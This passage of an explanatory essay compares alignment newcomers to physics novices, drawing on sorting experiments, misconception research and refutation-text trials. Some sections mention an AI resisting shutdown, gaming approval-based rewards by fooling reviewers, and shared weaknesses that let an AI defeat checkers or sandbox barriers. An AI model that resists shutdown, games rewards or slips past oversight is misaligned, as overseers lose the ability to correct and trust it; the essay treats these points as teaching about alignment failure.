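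A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to measuring how newcomers change their minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and 89 people answered both times. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

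| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The missing-knowledge explanation predicts this pattern, because the people with the most to learn changed their estimates the most. The groups had started with similar estimates, so in this audience, people who knew more about the topic were not more worried before the talk, unlike in Field's survey. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before it began was about 50%, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

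The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. People who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. More importantly, people can move towards a speaker's conclusion without learning to judge an argument, and the survey didn't ask anyone to explain why a proposal might fail. In the "expert" row, only two people out of ten lowered their estimates.

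The newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people whose risk estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. But Nanda's warning about premature confidence applies here too, because an hour with one persuasive speaker is enough to make people confident. A newcomer who met a different speaker first might have become just as confident in a different view.

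Researchers who know the arguments well still disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Many had published on AI systems that improve themselves or on related topics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical than staff at leading AI companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may have seen evidence that academics hadn't, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work at such companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the size of the divide is uncertain, but unfamiliarity with the basic arguments is unlikely to explain it.

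## Sorting experiments: how novices and experts see a problem

A newcomer who has heard that persuasive answers can fool a panel of human reviewers may still propose a panel of AI reviewers as a new idea. A researcher may see it as the same idea, because the same objection applies. Psychologists have studied a similar difference in physics by asking novices and experts which problems belong together.

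### Twenty-four physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) compared eight experts, who were advanced physics doctoral students, with eight novices, who were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into groups according to how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the solutions first. They then sorted the cards again, to check consistency, and explained their groups.

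The experts and novices looked alike on simple measures. The experts sorted the cards into 8.4 groups on average and the novices into 8.6, and both sorted them almost the same way the second time as the first. The experts were slower at first, taking 45 seconds a problem compared with the novices' 30, perhaps because they read each one more deeply.

The contents of the novices' and experts' groups were very different. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating discs, which one called "circular things", and seven grouped two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts instead paired one of those inclined-plane problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. Six experts also paired two problems that call for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). Experts and novices shared only five of the 20 group labels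 that several people used.

The novices sorted by surface features, meaning what a problem mentions. For Chi and colleagues, these were objects such as springs, physics terms such as "friction", and arrangements such as a block on a slope. The experts sorted by deep structure, the principle needed to solve a problem. For an alignment proposal, the deep structure would be the reason it fails.

### The man on the rope

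Textbook problems tend to pair certain objects with certain laws, which makes it hard to tell which of the two someone is sorting by. For a second study, Chi and colleagues therefore put together 20 problems that combined the same objects with different laws. In one pair, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The two problems differ only in the final question, which asks for the tension in the rope in one and for the man's speed when he lands in the other.

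Newton's second law gives the tension, and conservation of energy gives the speed. If the man weighs 80 kg, the block weighs 60 kg and he descends 5 metres, he loses about 980 joules more potential energy than the block gains. That difference sets all 140 kg moving at about 3.7 metres per second.

One novice sorted these problems almost entirely by object, and explained one group as "Always a block of some mass hanging down". He also labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although the main law they required was conservation of momentum. A professor's groups matched the intended laws for all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate was in between. He recognised force problems but separated those with springs from those with inclined planes.

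This second study is often cited alongside the first, but it is much weaker evidence. Chi and colleagues reported how only four people sorted the problems. One of the four, a professor, had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the problems. Another, a graduate student, put four problems under laws other than the intended ones.

The novices probably did notice the important words. *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* (Chi and VanLehn, 2012) describes related work in which experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and they chose largely the same ones. Chi and VanLehn suggest that experts also notice how those features combine. Suppose a cart starts from rest, rolls down a frictionless ramp and reaches the bottom at 2 metres per second. An expert considers the two speeds together and sees that the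 energy the cart had at the top because of its height must equal its energy of motion at the bottom, so the ramp is about 20 centimetres high, whatever the cart weighs. Chi and VanLehn call their hypothesis speculative, but it fits the newcomer who knows that reviewers can make mistakes and that an AI learns from their verdicts, yet doesn't put the two facts together.

### Larger classes and different problems

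The division between novices and experts was much less sharp in larger samples. Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, tested 403 students from three introductory classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors. They called a group "good" if it reflected the physics principles needed to solve the problems in it. Students in the calculus-based class put an average of 34% of the problems in good groups, compared with 19% in an algebra-based class that sorted the same problems.

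Mason and Singh found a large overlap between the calculus students and the graduate students. The graduate students differed more from the professors than from the calculus students. Chi and colleagues' experts were graduate students, so their famous contrast between novices and experts compared people at two fairly early stages of training.

Mason and Singh also found less sorting by surface features than the 1981 study had. Half of the 1981 novices made a group for inclined planes. Only seven of the original problems were still available, and on those, 19% of Mason and Singh's students made such a group. On the same seven problems, 31% named energy principles, which none of the eight original novices had done. If 31% of novices in general would name energy principles, about one in twenty random groups of eight would include nobody who did. Chance may therefore explain some of the difference,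 as may the choice of problems and changes in physics teaching.

A sort also doesn't show everything a person knows. One student told Mason and Singh that he had labelled a group "friction" because he found "force" too vague, and other students chose such labels even though they knew that Newton's second law would solve the problem. Experts don't always agree on the right category either. One can also find the speed of the man on the rope from the forces, by first working out his acceleration. When two laws would work, Chi and colleagues had classified the problem by the one that gave the simplest or most elegant solution. The professors Mason and Singh consulted disagreed about whether elegance should count, so Mason and Singh did not try to repeat the second study.

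Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, asked 18 physics professors and 23 novices to sort 50 problems. To compare two people, he counted the pairs of problems that one had grouped together and the other had not. The largest differences were between "stackers", who made a few big piles and often put a problem in more than one, and "spreaders", who made many small piles. These differences had little to do with expertise, and both types included professors and novices. Wolf mentions an informal survey suggesting that most attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail and that the failures go unpublished. One reason may be that expertise was only the second-largest source of variation.

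Wolf then looked for small sets of problems that separated the professors from the novices. The sets that worked best covered a wide range of textbook chapters, required different solution methods, and were fairly easy. Wolf describes such a set as "rigged". He also recounts an earlier study by Veldhuis, in which two sets of textbook problems gave no clear result. When Veldhuis used problems that each combined one law with one prominent surface feature, the experts sorted by law, but the novices' behaviour was more complicated than Chi and colleagues had described.

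Choosing problems this way is legitimate, because an experimenter can't tell how people are sorting unless the two ways of sorting give different groups. The experiments show that novices and experts can see the same problem differently, but the selection makes the results much less informative about how often this happens with other problems.

### Experts and misleading appearances

Surface features affect experts too. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mostly on deep structure, but surface similarity clearly made their judgments worse. In a second experiment, among novices with the same amount of experience, those who used principles more also scored higher at solving problems.

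More able students may simply do both things better, but there is some evidence that attending to principles itself changes how people judge problems. In *Constraining novices to perform expert-like problem analyses* (1992), novices who had to analyse problems in terms of principles, concepts and procedures later judged similarity more as experts do.

Surface features are often useful clues. Blessing and Ross (1994), in *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*, showed algebra problems one phrase at a time to 12 graduates of a school specialising in mathematics and science. When the story was typical of the problem type, such as cars driving in a problem about distance and speed, they needed to read 29% of the text to identify the type. They needed 55% when the story was neutral and 79% when it suggested the wrong type. In about a quarter of cases with misleading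 stories, they failed to identify the type correctly even after reading the whole problem.

Alignment researchers may use a similar shortcut. If most proposals that begin with a second AI checking the first have the same weakness, a researcher can usually anticipate it from the opening sentence. This saves time, but it could lead them to dismiss a proposal that starts the same way and then deals with the weakness. Surface features could therefore mislead experienced researchers as well as newcomers.

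### Six alignment proposals, sorted twice

No one appears to have published a sorting experiment with alignment newcomers. The six proposals below are invented to show what one might look like. They combine three surface features with two reasons for failure, much as Chi and colleagues combined objects with physical laws.

| What the proposal mentions | Fails because people can't tell good work from work that only looks good | Fails because the safeguards share a weakness |
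|---|---|---|
| A second AI | A second AI criticises the first one's plans and earns a reward whenever a person finds the criticism convincing | A copy of the AI checks the original's work |
| Human ratings | People rate the AI's answers, and training rewards high ratings | Ten people rate each answer, all relying on the same faulty summary of the evidence |
| A restricted system | The AI has no internet access and can only give advice, which people follow if it persuades them | Three barriers surround the AI, all running on the same operating system |

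Sorting the proposals by what they mention gives three groups, one for each row, while sorting them by why they fail gives two, one for each column. The copy of the AI and the three barriers have almost nothing in common on the surface, but a fault in the AI may also be present in its copy, and a single flaw in the operating system may open all three barriers.

The columns are more useful for repairing the proposals. A designer could fix the proposals on the right by using a checker with different training, giving the raters independent evidence, or building the barriers on different systems. These changes would not be enough for those on the left, where the designer has to make the work easier to check.

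Suppose a newcomer suggests having a copy of the AI check the original and learns that the two may share faults. If the newcomer remembers this as an objection to using a second AI, the three barriers will seem like a new idea to which the objection doesn't apply. The newcomer may also overgeneralize and reject every proposal with a second AI, including one whose checker has quite different faults.

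Real proposals are seldom this easy to sort. A persuasive answer could fool ten raters even if they had ten independent summaries, so that proposal could go in either column. Physicists also agree on which laws apply to a textbook problem, while alignment researchers may disagree about why a proposal fails, or whether it does.

Researchers don't always sort by deep structure themselves. The organisers of the diamond contest grouped entries by the counterexample that defeated them, but Wentworth's largest category, training an AI to help align AI, is based on what the proposals mention. It would include both proposals in the table's first row, which fail for different reasons. A researcher who tells a newcomer "we've heard that one before" may therefore have noticed only a surface similarity.

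### Recognising an old idea and having a new one

If newcomers see alignment proposals roughly as novices see physics problems, that would explain why they mistake an old idea for a new one. According to Chi and VanLehn, most studies find that students who have solved one problem struggle with another that has the same deep structure but a different story. In a well-known example, a general captures a fortress by dividing his army and attacking from many sides at once. A doctor could destroy a tumour the same way, by aiming rays at it from many sides, each too weak to harm the healthy tissue it passes through, but people who have read about the general often don't think of this.

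Someone who knows a solution from a problem about armies may not see that it applies to a problem about tumours. This person has the relevant fact and need not hold any wrong belief about either subject, so neither missing knowledge nor a misconception describes the failure very well. A newcomer may likewise understand and accept an objection but not notice that it applies to the next proposal. Similarly, in the two experiments on arithmetic equations in *Problem Representation in Experts and Novices*, novices could attend to a mathematical principle when no surface feature competed with it, but they failed to carry this over.

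One could test for this by asking the newcomer, "Does the objection to your last idea apply here too?" A newcomer who immediately sees that it does probably just needed the reminder. One who can explain the objection but insists, without a good reason, that it doesn't apply more likely has a misconception.

Sorting experiments can't explain why the idea came to mind. The physics students were given problems to group, whereas a newcomer to alignment has to think of a proposal. Failing to recognise an old idea doesn't make anyone more likely to think of approval training than of something nobody has suggested. This is even clearer with a newcomer's first proposal, when there is no earlier objection to recognise. The explanation has to come from what the person already believed about minds and machines, or from the tools they were used to, as with Wentworth's machine-learning engineers who suggest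 training another model.

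## Why some wrong ideas survive teaching

Students begin their first physics course after years of throwing, pushing and dropping things, and some of the beliefs they have formed outlast the course. One of the best-studied is that a moving object carries a force that keeps it going and gradually runs out. Many students describe this force in much the same way as medieval scholars, who called it impetus.

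### The coin and the curved tube

In a 1982 study, the education researcher John Clement asked university students to draw the forces on a coin tossed straight up, while it was still rising. Ignoring air resistance, gravity is the only force on the coin once it has left the hand, so the correct drawing has a single arrow pointing down. Many students added an arrow pointing up, which they explained as the "force of the throw". *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think* (Robertson, Goodhew and Heron, 2022) gives Clement's figure as 75% for students who had already been taught the relevant material.

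Everyday experience does little to correct the mistake. A coin thrown upwards slows down, stops and falls back. It slows because gravity pulls on it the whole time, but a student who thinks the force of the throw is running out expects to see the same thing.

The two explanations make different predictions in less familiar cases. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, showed 47 students a diagram of a ball rolling through a C-shaped tube and asked them to draw its path after it leaves the tube. The ball rolls straight, because nothing bends its path once it is out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* (1980), 33% of the students drew a curve, and 51% did so for a spiral tube. In interviews, some said that the tube gives the ball a curving momentum, which eventually dissipates. Thirty-two of the 47 had taken physics,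 but only ten of those had taken it at college, so Clement's result is better evidence that the idea survives a university course.

The idea may be less persistent than these studies made it seem. Robertson and colleagues gave slightly modified versions of the classic questions to students at six American universities who had already studied forces, and 644 of them answered the coin question. On every question, a smaller share of students gave impetus-like answers than in the original studies. On a pendulum question, the share was at most 14.5% overall, compared with 63% originally, though it ranged from 4.5% to 37% between courses. Robertson and colleagues can't tell whether the original studies overgeneralised, whether today's students start with fewer such ideas, or whether teaching has improved. All the courses they studied drew on research into how students learn physics, so an idea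 that survives one kind of course may not survive another.

### A test made of tempting answers

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test built around these beliefs. Each wrong answer would seem natural to a student with a particular belief, and the paper lists 28 such beliefs with the answers that suggest them.

One question describes a small car pushing a broken-down truck and asks how hard each pushes on the other. The forces are equal, by Newton's third law. A student who answers that the truck pushes harder probably thinks that heavier things exert more force. A student who picks the car may think that the most active thing exerts the most force, and one who says the truck doesn't push at all may think that only active things exert force. A teacher can therefore learn more from a wrong answer than from a right one, especially since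 students in interviews fairly often gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

Guessing on the test would give a score of about 20%. In regular high-school classes in Arizona, 612 students averaged 27% before their physics course and 48% after it. A regular course at Arizona State University raised the average from 52% to 63%. Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year physics graduate students and found that two still believed in impetus. He could lead both to correct their mistakes by asking about each mistake separately.

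Hestenes and colleagues add that few physicists remember ever believing any of this, although research suggests that everyone does before learning physics. Some experienced alignment researchers may likewise have forgotten how sensible their own first ideas seemed, which would make a newcomer's mistake look more foolish to them than it is.

### Answering against the clock

People who give the right answer may still be drawn to the old one. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested this in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011) by asking 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth", which looks true to anyone watching the sky.

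| Subject | A statement on which they conflict | Correct when they agree | Correct when they conflict | Seconds when they agree | Seconds when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 1/13 is greater than 1/30 (true) | 90% | 74% | 3.53 | 4.13 |
| Physiology | Coral is alive (true) | 94% | 71% | 2.83 | 3.35 |
| Astronomy | The sun revolves around the Earth (false) | 83% | 66% | 3.46 | 3.70 |
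| Heat | Coats produce heat (false) | 85% | 61% | 3.59 | 4.15 |
| Mechanics | A moving bullet loses force (false) | 78% | 50% | 4.00 | 4.15 |

Students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, and in mechanics they did no better than chance. But errors alone don't show that an old idea has survived learning, because some students may never have learned the science. The delays are more informative, because students took significantly longer over conflicting statements in nine of the ten subjects even when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. This suggests that students knew the right answer but still had to overcome another one.

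The full study, published in 2012, tested 150 students and found the same pattern, as Bonar reports in *Science Fact or Fiction*. Students who knew more about a subject took longer over its conflicting statements than those who knew less. This would be expected if two ideas compete, since a student who has only the intuitive idea has nothing to suppress. A student with a large delay on one topic was hardly more likely than anyone else to have one on another, so the delays weren't a trait of particular students.

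People may also be slower to judge conflicting statements because those statements tend to be less familiar. For example, another statement was that cold pennies are denser than hot ones, which most people have had little reason to consider. The comparison is fairer when the statements share a predicate. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024), students judged whether bricks and bubbles have weight, and they were still about an eighth of a second slower on the conflicting statements.

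Shtulman and Young also gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson that corrected common mistakes about either living things or matter. Accuracy on the conflicting statements in the subject they had studied rose from 81% to 92%. The students also answered faster, but by just as much in the subject they had not studied, so the gain in speed came from practice with the task. Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to favour the scientific answer but can't eliminate the conflict altogether, though a seven-minute lesson is weak evidence for the second claim.

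Professional scientists show a similar effect. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether physical scientists would accept false explanations that give natural things a purpose, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Eighty scientists judged 100 statements each. Half the scientists had just over three seconds per statement and the rest had no time limit. The hurried scientists accepted 29% of the purpose-based explanations and the unhurried ones 15% (Jarrett, 2012, *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*). Time pressure barely affected their judgments of other false statements, so it did not simply make them more error-prone overall.

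Even when hurried, the scientists rejected most of these explanations, and they accepted far fewer than students and members of the public did. But humanities scholars did about as well. Long education seems to help people resist these explanations, with no measurable added benefit from scientific training. One reason may be that the scientists were working outside their own fields, since a physicist has little professional reason to think about why trees produce oxygen. Shtulman and Young raise the same problem about several studies of experts. Nobody has yet shown that specialists' old ideas resurface as much on questions they answer every day.

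Both experiments suggest that learning often suppresses an intuitive idea without erasing it. If learning about alignment works the same way, a newcomer could understand and sincerely accept an objection, then fall back on the original intuition a week later when thinking about something else.

### Theories, categories or fragments

Researchers disagree about what the surviving idea consists of, and their answers lead to different expectations about how to correct it.

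The psychologist Stella Vosniadou thinks that a few basic assumptions hold a child's beliefs about a subject together, much as in a scientific theory. Young children assume that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall down. When adults tell them that the Earth is round, some decide that people live on a flat surface inside a hollow ball. These children have accepted the new fact but kept their assumptions. If she is right, correcting one belief at a time produces more hybrids like the hollow Earth, so a teacher has to change the assumptions. A student's mistakes should also be consistent from one question to the next.

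Chi thinks the most persistent mistakes come from putting a concept in the wrong category. Students often treat heat as a substance that moves from one object to another, when it is a process involving many colliding particles. Someone who makes this mistake can learn many more facts about heat and still think they all describe a substance. If Chi is right, these students need to learn about the right category first, and several errors should then disappear together.

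Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks most intuitive knowledge comes in small pieces. For example, people learn from experience that more effort brings a bigger result, or that motion dies away. They then assemble an answer from whichever pieces a question brings to mind. Each piece is right in some situations, so a teacher should help students learn where it applies instead of trying to remove it. If he is right, a small change in a question's wording or setting can change the answer.

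There is evidence for each side. College students predict the path of something leaving a curved tube more accurately when the example is familiar, but solving the familiar version doesn't help them with the abstract one, which looks like knowledge in pieces. McCloskey's students also drew a curved path more often for the spiral tube than for the C-shaped one. If they held a single theory that curved motion continues, the two rates might be similar, although an impetus theory could explain the difference if a longer curve gives the ball more impetus. On the other hand, diSessa's own early study, *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics*, found some order in how schoolchildren learned to steer a computer-controlled object that obeyed Newton's laws. They seemed to move through a series of distinct theories rather than improve continuously.

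The speed experiments can't show which account is right, because either a whole theory or a single fragment could cause a delay. The accounts may also suit different subjects. Everyone has handled moving objects since infancy and could have built up a theory of them, but most people have had only a few years to form ideas about advanced AI. Their intuitions about it probably come from experience with people, animals and machines.

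### Four tests for a proposal

These studies suggest some questions to ask about a recurring alignment proposal.

- **Does one fact dispose of it?** If a newcomer learns the fact and drops the idea for good, the problem was missing knowledge.
- **Does it return in a new form?** A misconception should reappear in the newcomer's next proposals, with the same assumption behind a different mechanism.
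- **Do people with different backgrounds suggest it?** An intuition that comes from ordinary life should occur to lawyers and engineers alike, whereas a habit learned in one profession should mostly occur to its members.
- **Does it reappear in experts under pressure?** If experts find the idea tempting when they have to answer quickly, they have probably suppressed it.

Each of these tests can give the wrong answer. Someone who keeps an idea after hearing the objection may have a good reason to reject the objection. Competent researchers also repair their proposals and try again, and people with different backgrounds can arrive at the same sound idea.

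No one appears to have run the last test on alignment researchers. An experimenter could ask them to judge quickly whether paired statements are true, such as "A thief can understand the law and break it" and "An AI can understand its instructions and break them". Both are true, but the second should take longer to judge if experts still have to suppress the idea that understanding leads to obedience. It would be hard to find enough statements whose truth alignment researchers agree on, whereas physicists agree that coats don't produce heat.

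### Five proposals classified

The classification below is conjecture. It relies on lists, interviews and a contest that other people designed for other purposes, and nobody has followed individual newcomers to see which ideas they give up. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for each classification, not how good the proposal is.

| Proposal | Candidate intuition | Likeliest explanation | Evidence |
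|---|---|---|---|
| "Switch it off" | A machine is a tool | Missing knowledge, plus real disagreement | Moderate |
| "Reward approval" | Praise teaches goodness | Misconception | Weak |
| "Raise it like a child" | A mind that people treat well turns out well | Misconception | Very weak |
| "Learn our values by watching us" | A capable mind will understand what we meant | Misconception mixed with a sound idea | Weak |
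| "Use AI to align AI" | None needed | Familiar tools, and often a sound idea | Moderate |

People with very different backgrounds suggest simply switching off a dangerous AI, including about a third of the machine-learning respondents in Field's survey. The proposal overlooks Russell's point that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The few respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" were less confident that switching the AI off would work.

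One fact can't be the whole explanation, however, because many of Field's respondents already expected advanced AI to try to preserve itself. Some of those who still trust the off switch may disagree about AI's capabilities, which is not a misconception. Others may see AI as a tool. Respondents who expected AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to trust the switch, and Chi's account could explain why. If people categorize AI as a tool, an explanation of why it would resist shutdown won't make sense to them, because they don't expect tools to resist being turned off.

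The tool intuition is harder to judge than a physics error because it is partly right. Current AI systems usually do stop when people tell them to. The two sides disagree in part about whether future systems will too.

**Reward approval.** Of the four candidate intuitions, "praise teaches goodness" most resembles impetus. It is right in nearly all the cases people know. Parents praise a child for sharing, and the child usually becomes more generous. But the child also has other reasons to care about people, so praise doesn't have to produce the generosity on its own, just as the throw doesn't have to keep the coin moving. The intuition fails when a learner has only praise to learn from and can earn it in some way that is easier than being good.

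The proposal also seems easy to adapt, for example by replacing the single reviewer with a panel or a second AI, but nobody has counted how often real newcomers move from one version to the next. The diamond contest is only indirect evidence, because its published results don't show why entrants repeated ideas whose flaws were already in print. The obstacle might also be the mathematics of strong selection, which surprises people with no particular belief about praise.

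In a good experiment, researchers would explain the objection to newcomers, check that they understood it, and a month later ask them to assess a mix of sound proposals and proposals with the same flaw in an unfamiliar setting. If most of them spotted the flaw without rejecting the sound proposals, "misconception" would be the wrong word.

The proposal to raise an AI like a child rests on the intuition that a mind will turn out well if people treat it well. There is good evidence that people readily see minds in things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, most of them as people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people rated a computer more favourably when they entered the rating on that computer than when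 they used a different one. The participants denied that they would be polite to a machine. Chatbots give people much more to respond to. In a survey of 300 American adults that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, about two-thirds thought that ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience.

The closest parallel to the speed experiments is a study in which the psychologist Michael Barlev asked Christians to judge statements about God. They answered more slowly and less accurately when doctrine conflicted with what is true of people. For example, Christianity teaches that all God's beliefs are true, but people have false beliefs. Learning that God is different had not erased the participants' ordinary assumptions about persons. People who sincerely agree that an AI is not a human being might likewise still reason about it as if it were one.

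None of these experiments asked anyone how to make an AI safe, so it is a guess that people propose raising an AI like a child because they see a mind in it. It is also unclear how many newcomers make this proposal, since it is not among the eight questions on AISafety.info and does not appear prominently on Wentworth's list. Developers have also had some success with training models on written principles. Someone who proposes an upbringing for an AI is not making the mistake if they know that children bring social instincts to theirs and have an idea of what could replace those instincts in an AI.

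The proposal that an AI should learn our values by watching us may rest on the intuition that a capable mind will understand what people meant. At least two groups support it. Theorists reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, according to Wentworth, and people without that training suggest telling the AI to figure out what we want and do it. Because the two groups reach the idea from different directions, there is some evidence that it comes from an everyday intuition, though they may share only the wording.

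People overestimate how clearly they communicate. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had people tap out the rhythms of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 of 120. Someone who thinks their values are obvious from their behaviour may be making the same mistake, because they already know the values that an observer would have to infer.

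This intuition has held up better than the others, however. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing and can usually work out what a person means by a vague request, which many critics once thought would be very difficult. It is still doubtful whether understanding what people want leads a model to care about it. A newcomer who accepts this gap between understanding and caring for 80,000 Hours's historian, but not for a machine, shows signs of a misconception. A newcomer who had never separated the two ideas was only missing a distinction, and will probably remember it after hearing it once.

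A related mistake may come from the way people think about purpose. The scientists in Kelemen's experiment attributed to trees a purpose that trees don't have. Designers do build an AI system for a purpose, but the system may not have adopted that purpose as its own goal. Newcomers may overlook this difference because it hardly matters for familiar artefacts such as kettles, which have no goals of their own. This, too, is a guess about what newcomers are thinking.

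Wentworth thought that newcomers from machine learning were especially likely to suggest using AI to align AI. This points to professional habit more than to a universal intuition about minds, since these newcomers train models every day. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study converged in a similar way, apparently because they drew on the same literature.

Using one system to check another has worked on failures that researchers can measure, though some newcomers may need a reminder that the two systems can share the same faults. The idea is a misconception only if a newcomer assumes that a checker must be reliable because its job is to check. There seems to be no evidence about how common that assumption is.

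### When two intuitions disagree

Two of these candidate intuitions contradict each other. If AI is only a tool, it has no wishes that could make it resist an off switch, but it also has no good will that would lead it to do what people meant. A newcomer may think of AI as a tool when discussing shutdown and as well-meaning when discussing values.

If Vosniadou is right, people should tend not to contradict themselves about AI, because their beliefs would rest on shared assumptions. If diSessa is right, they should contradict themselves often, because different questions bring different pieces of knowledge to mind. The evidence is divided. Field found that his respondents' beliefs about tools, off switches and risk went together, which favours Vosniadou's account. But at least 18 of the researchers Gates interviewed called the same argument both valid and invalid within an hour. That fits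 diSessa's account better, though they may just have been thinking aloud.

A mentor could check for the contradiction by asking a newcomer why an AI would let people switch it off, and later why it would care what they meant. If the newcomer describes two quite different machines, repeating the objection to either proposal is unlikely to help much. The mentor would do better to show the newcomer both answers together and ask which machine they expect people to build.

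## Classroom trials: which kinds of teaching change wrong ideas

Science teachers have long tried to get students to notice when two of their beliefs conflict. Much of the theory behind this comes from *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), by Posner, Strike and colleagues. They thought students, like scientists, would seldom abandon a central idea because of one awkward result, and they set out four conditions for replacing such an idea. The learner has to become dissatisfied with the old idea, usually after meeting several puzzles it can't solve. The new idea has to be intelligible, so that the learner can imagine a world in which it is true. It also has to be plausible, which means it must seem able to solve those puzzles and fit the learner's other knowledge. Finally, it should be useful, leading to insights that the old idea did not.

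Posner and colleagues illustrated this with interviews about Einstein's special relativity, in which moving clocks run slow. One student read an explanation of the result and still believed that time passes at the same rate everywhere. She fitted the result into her old view by comparing the clock readings to potential energy, whose value depends on where you set zero. A tutor on the course thought that a moving rod only looks shorter.

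A conflicting result helps only if the learner understands why it conflicts, thinks the conflict needs resolving, cares about consistency, and can't explain the result away. A newcomer who hears that an AI fooled its reviewer may blame the reviewer and keep the plan. Posner and colleagues expected real change to involve "much fumbling about, many false starts and mistakes". Their paper offers a theory and a few interviews, so evidence that teaching can bring about such change has to come from later trials.

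### Refutation texts

A refutation text states a common wrong idea, says it is wrong, and explains the correct one. An ordinary textbook passage gives only the correct explanation, and readers may not notice that it contradicts what they believe.

In a typical experiment, researchers test people's knowledge, assign them at random to read a refutation text or an ordinary one, and test them again. In *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts*, undergraduates read about energy and took a delayed test. Those who read the refutation text learned more than the others but didn't remember more of the text. They also drew more inferences while reading, which suggests that they learned by connecting ideas rather than memorising the correction.

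Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies that had a total of 10,265 participants. Refutation texts improved the accuracy of readers' beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations more than ordinary texts did. An effect of that size means that the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of those who read an ordinary one. The gain is modest, but a page of text takes little effort to provide.

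But the effect varied a lot. Danielson and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly be from −0.53 to 1.26. If effects follow a bell curve, a refutation text would do worse than an ordinary text roughly one time in five. None of the 26 features they examined, including subject and text length, explained the variation, so a teacher can't easily predict which texts will fail.

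The changes may also be shallow. Danielson and colleagues point out that someone may learn that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility as an isolated fact, without understanding virology any better. They think more deeply rooted ideas may need longer, interactive teaching. If "praise teaches goodness" is a deeply rooted intuition, reading one page is unlikely to change it.

### Whether repeating a wrong idea strengthens it

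Danielson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread backfire from refutation texts. In the ten studies that measured belief in wrong ideas directly, refutation texts reduced it by 0.38 standard deviations compared with ordinary texts. Some teachers worry that a refutation text will make the wrong idea more familiar, or introduce it to people who had never thought of it. Readers might also defend a belief more strongly when a correction threatens their values. A refutation text that does worse than an ordinary one has not necessarily backfired, since both may have helped.

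More often, a correction works only partly. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations), but that the misinformation still substantially influenced people who had seen the correction. Corrections worked less well when people had thought of reasons to support the misinformation. A newcomer who has spent a month defending a proposal may therefore be harder to persuade than one who thought of it yesterday.

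Researchers still disagree about how well corrections of science misinformation work, partly because they define success differently. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) answers critics who had reanalysed its authors' data. It reserves "debunking" for showing people that a misconception is false, a stricter standard under which a correction could reduce belief in a misconception without debunking it. This dispute gives little reason to avoid mentioning a wrong idea, especially one that newcomers already think of on their own.

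### A refutation text for rewarding approval

The following text, of about 100 words, is for newcomers who suggest rewarding an AI whenever people approve of its work.

| Part | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| States the idea | Many people think that if we reward an AI whenever people approve of its work, it will learn to do good work. | Brings the reader's own reasoning to mind |
| Says that it is wrong | That does not follow. | Keeps the reader from taking the idea as advice |
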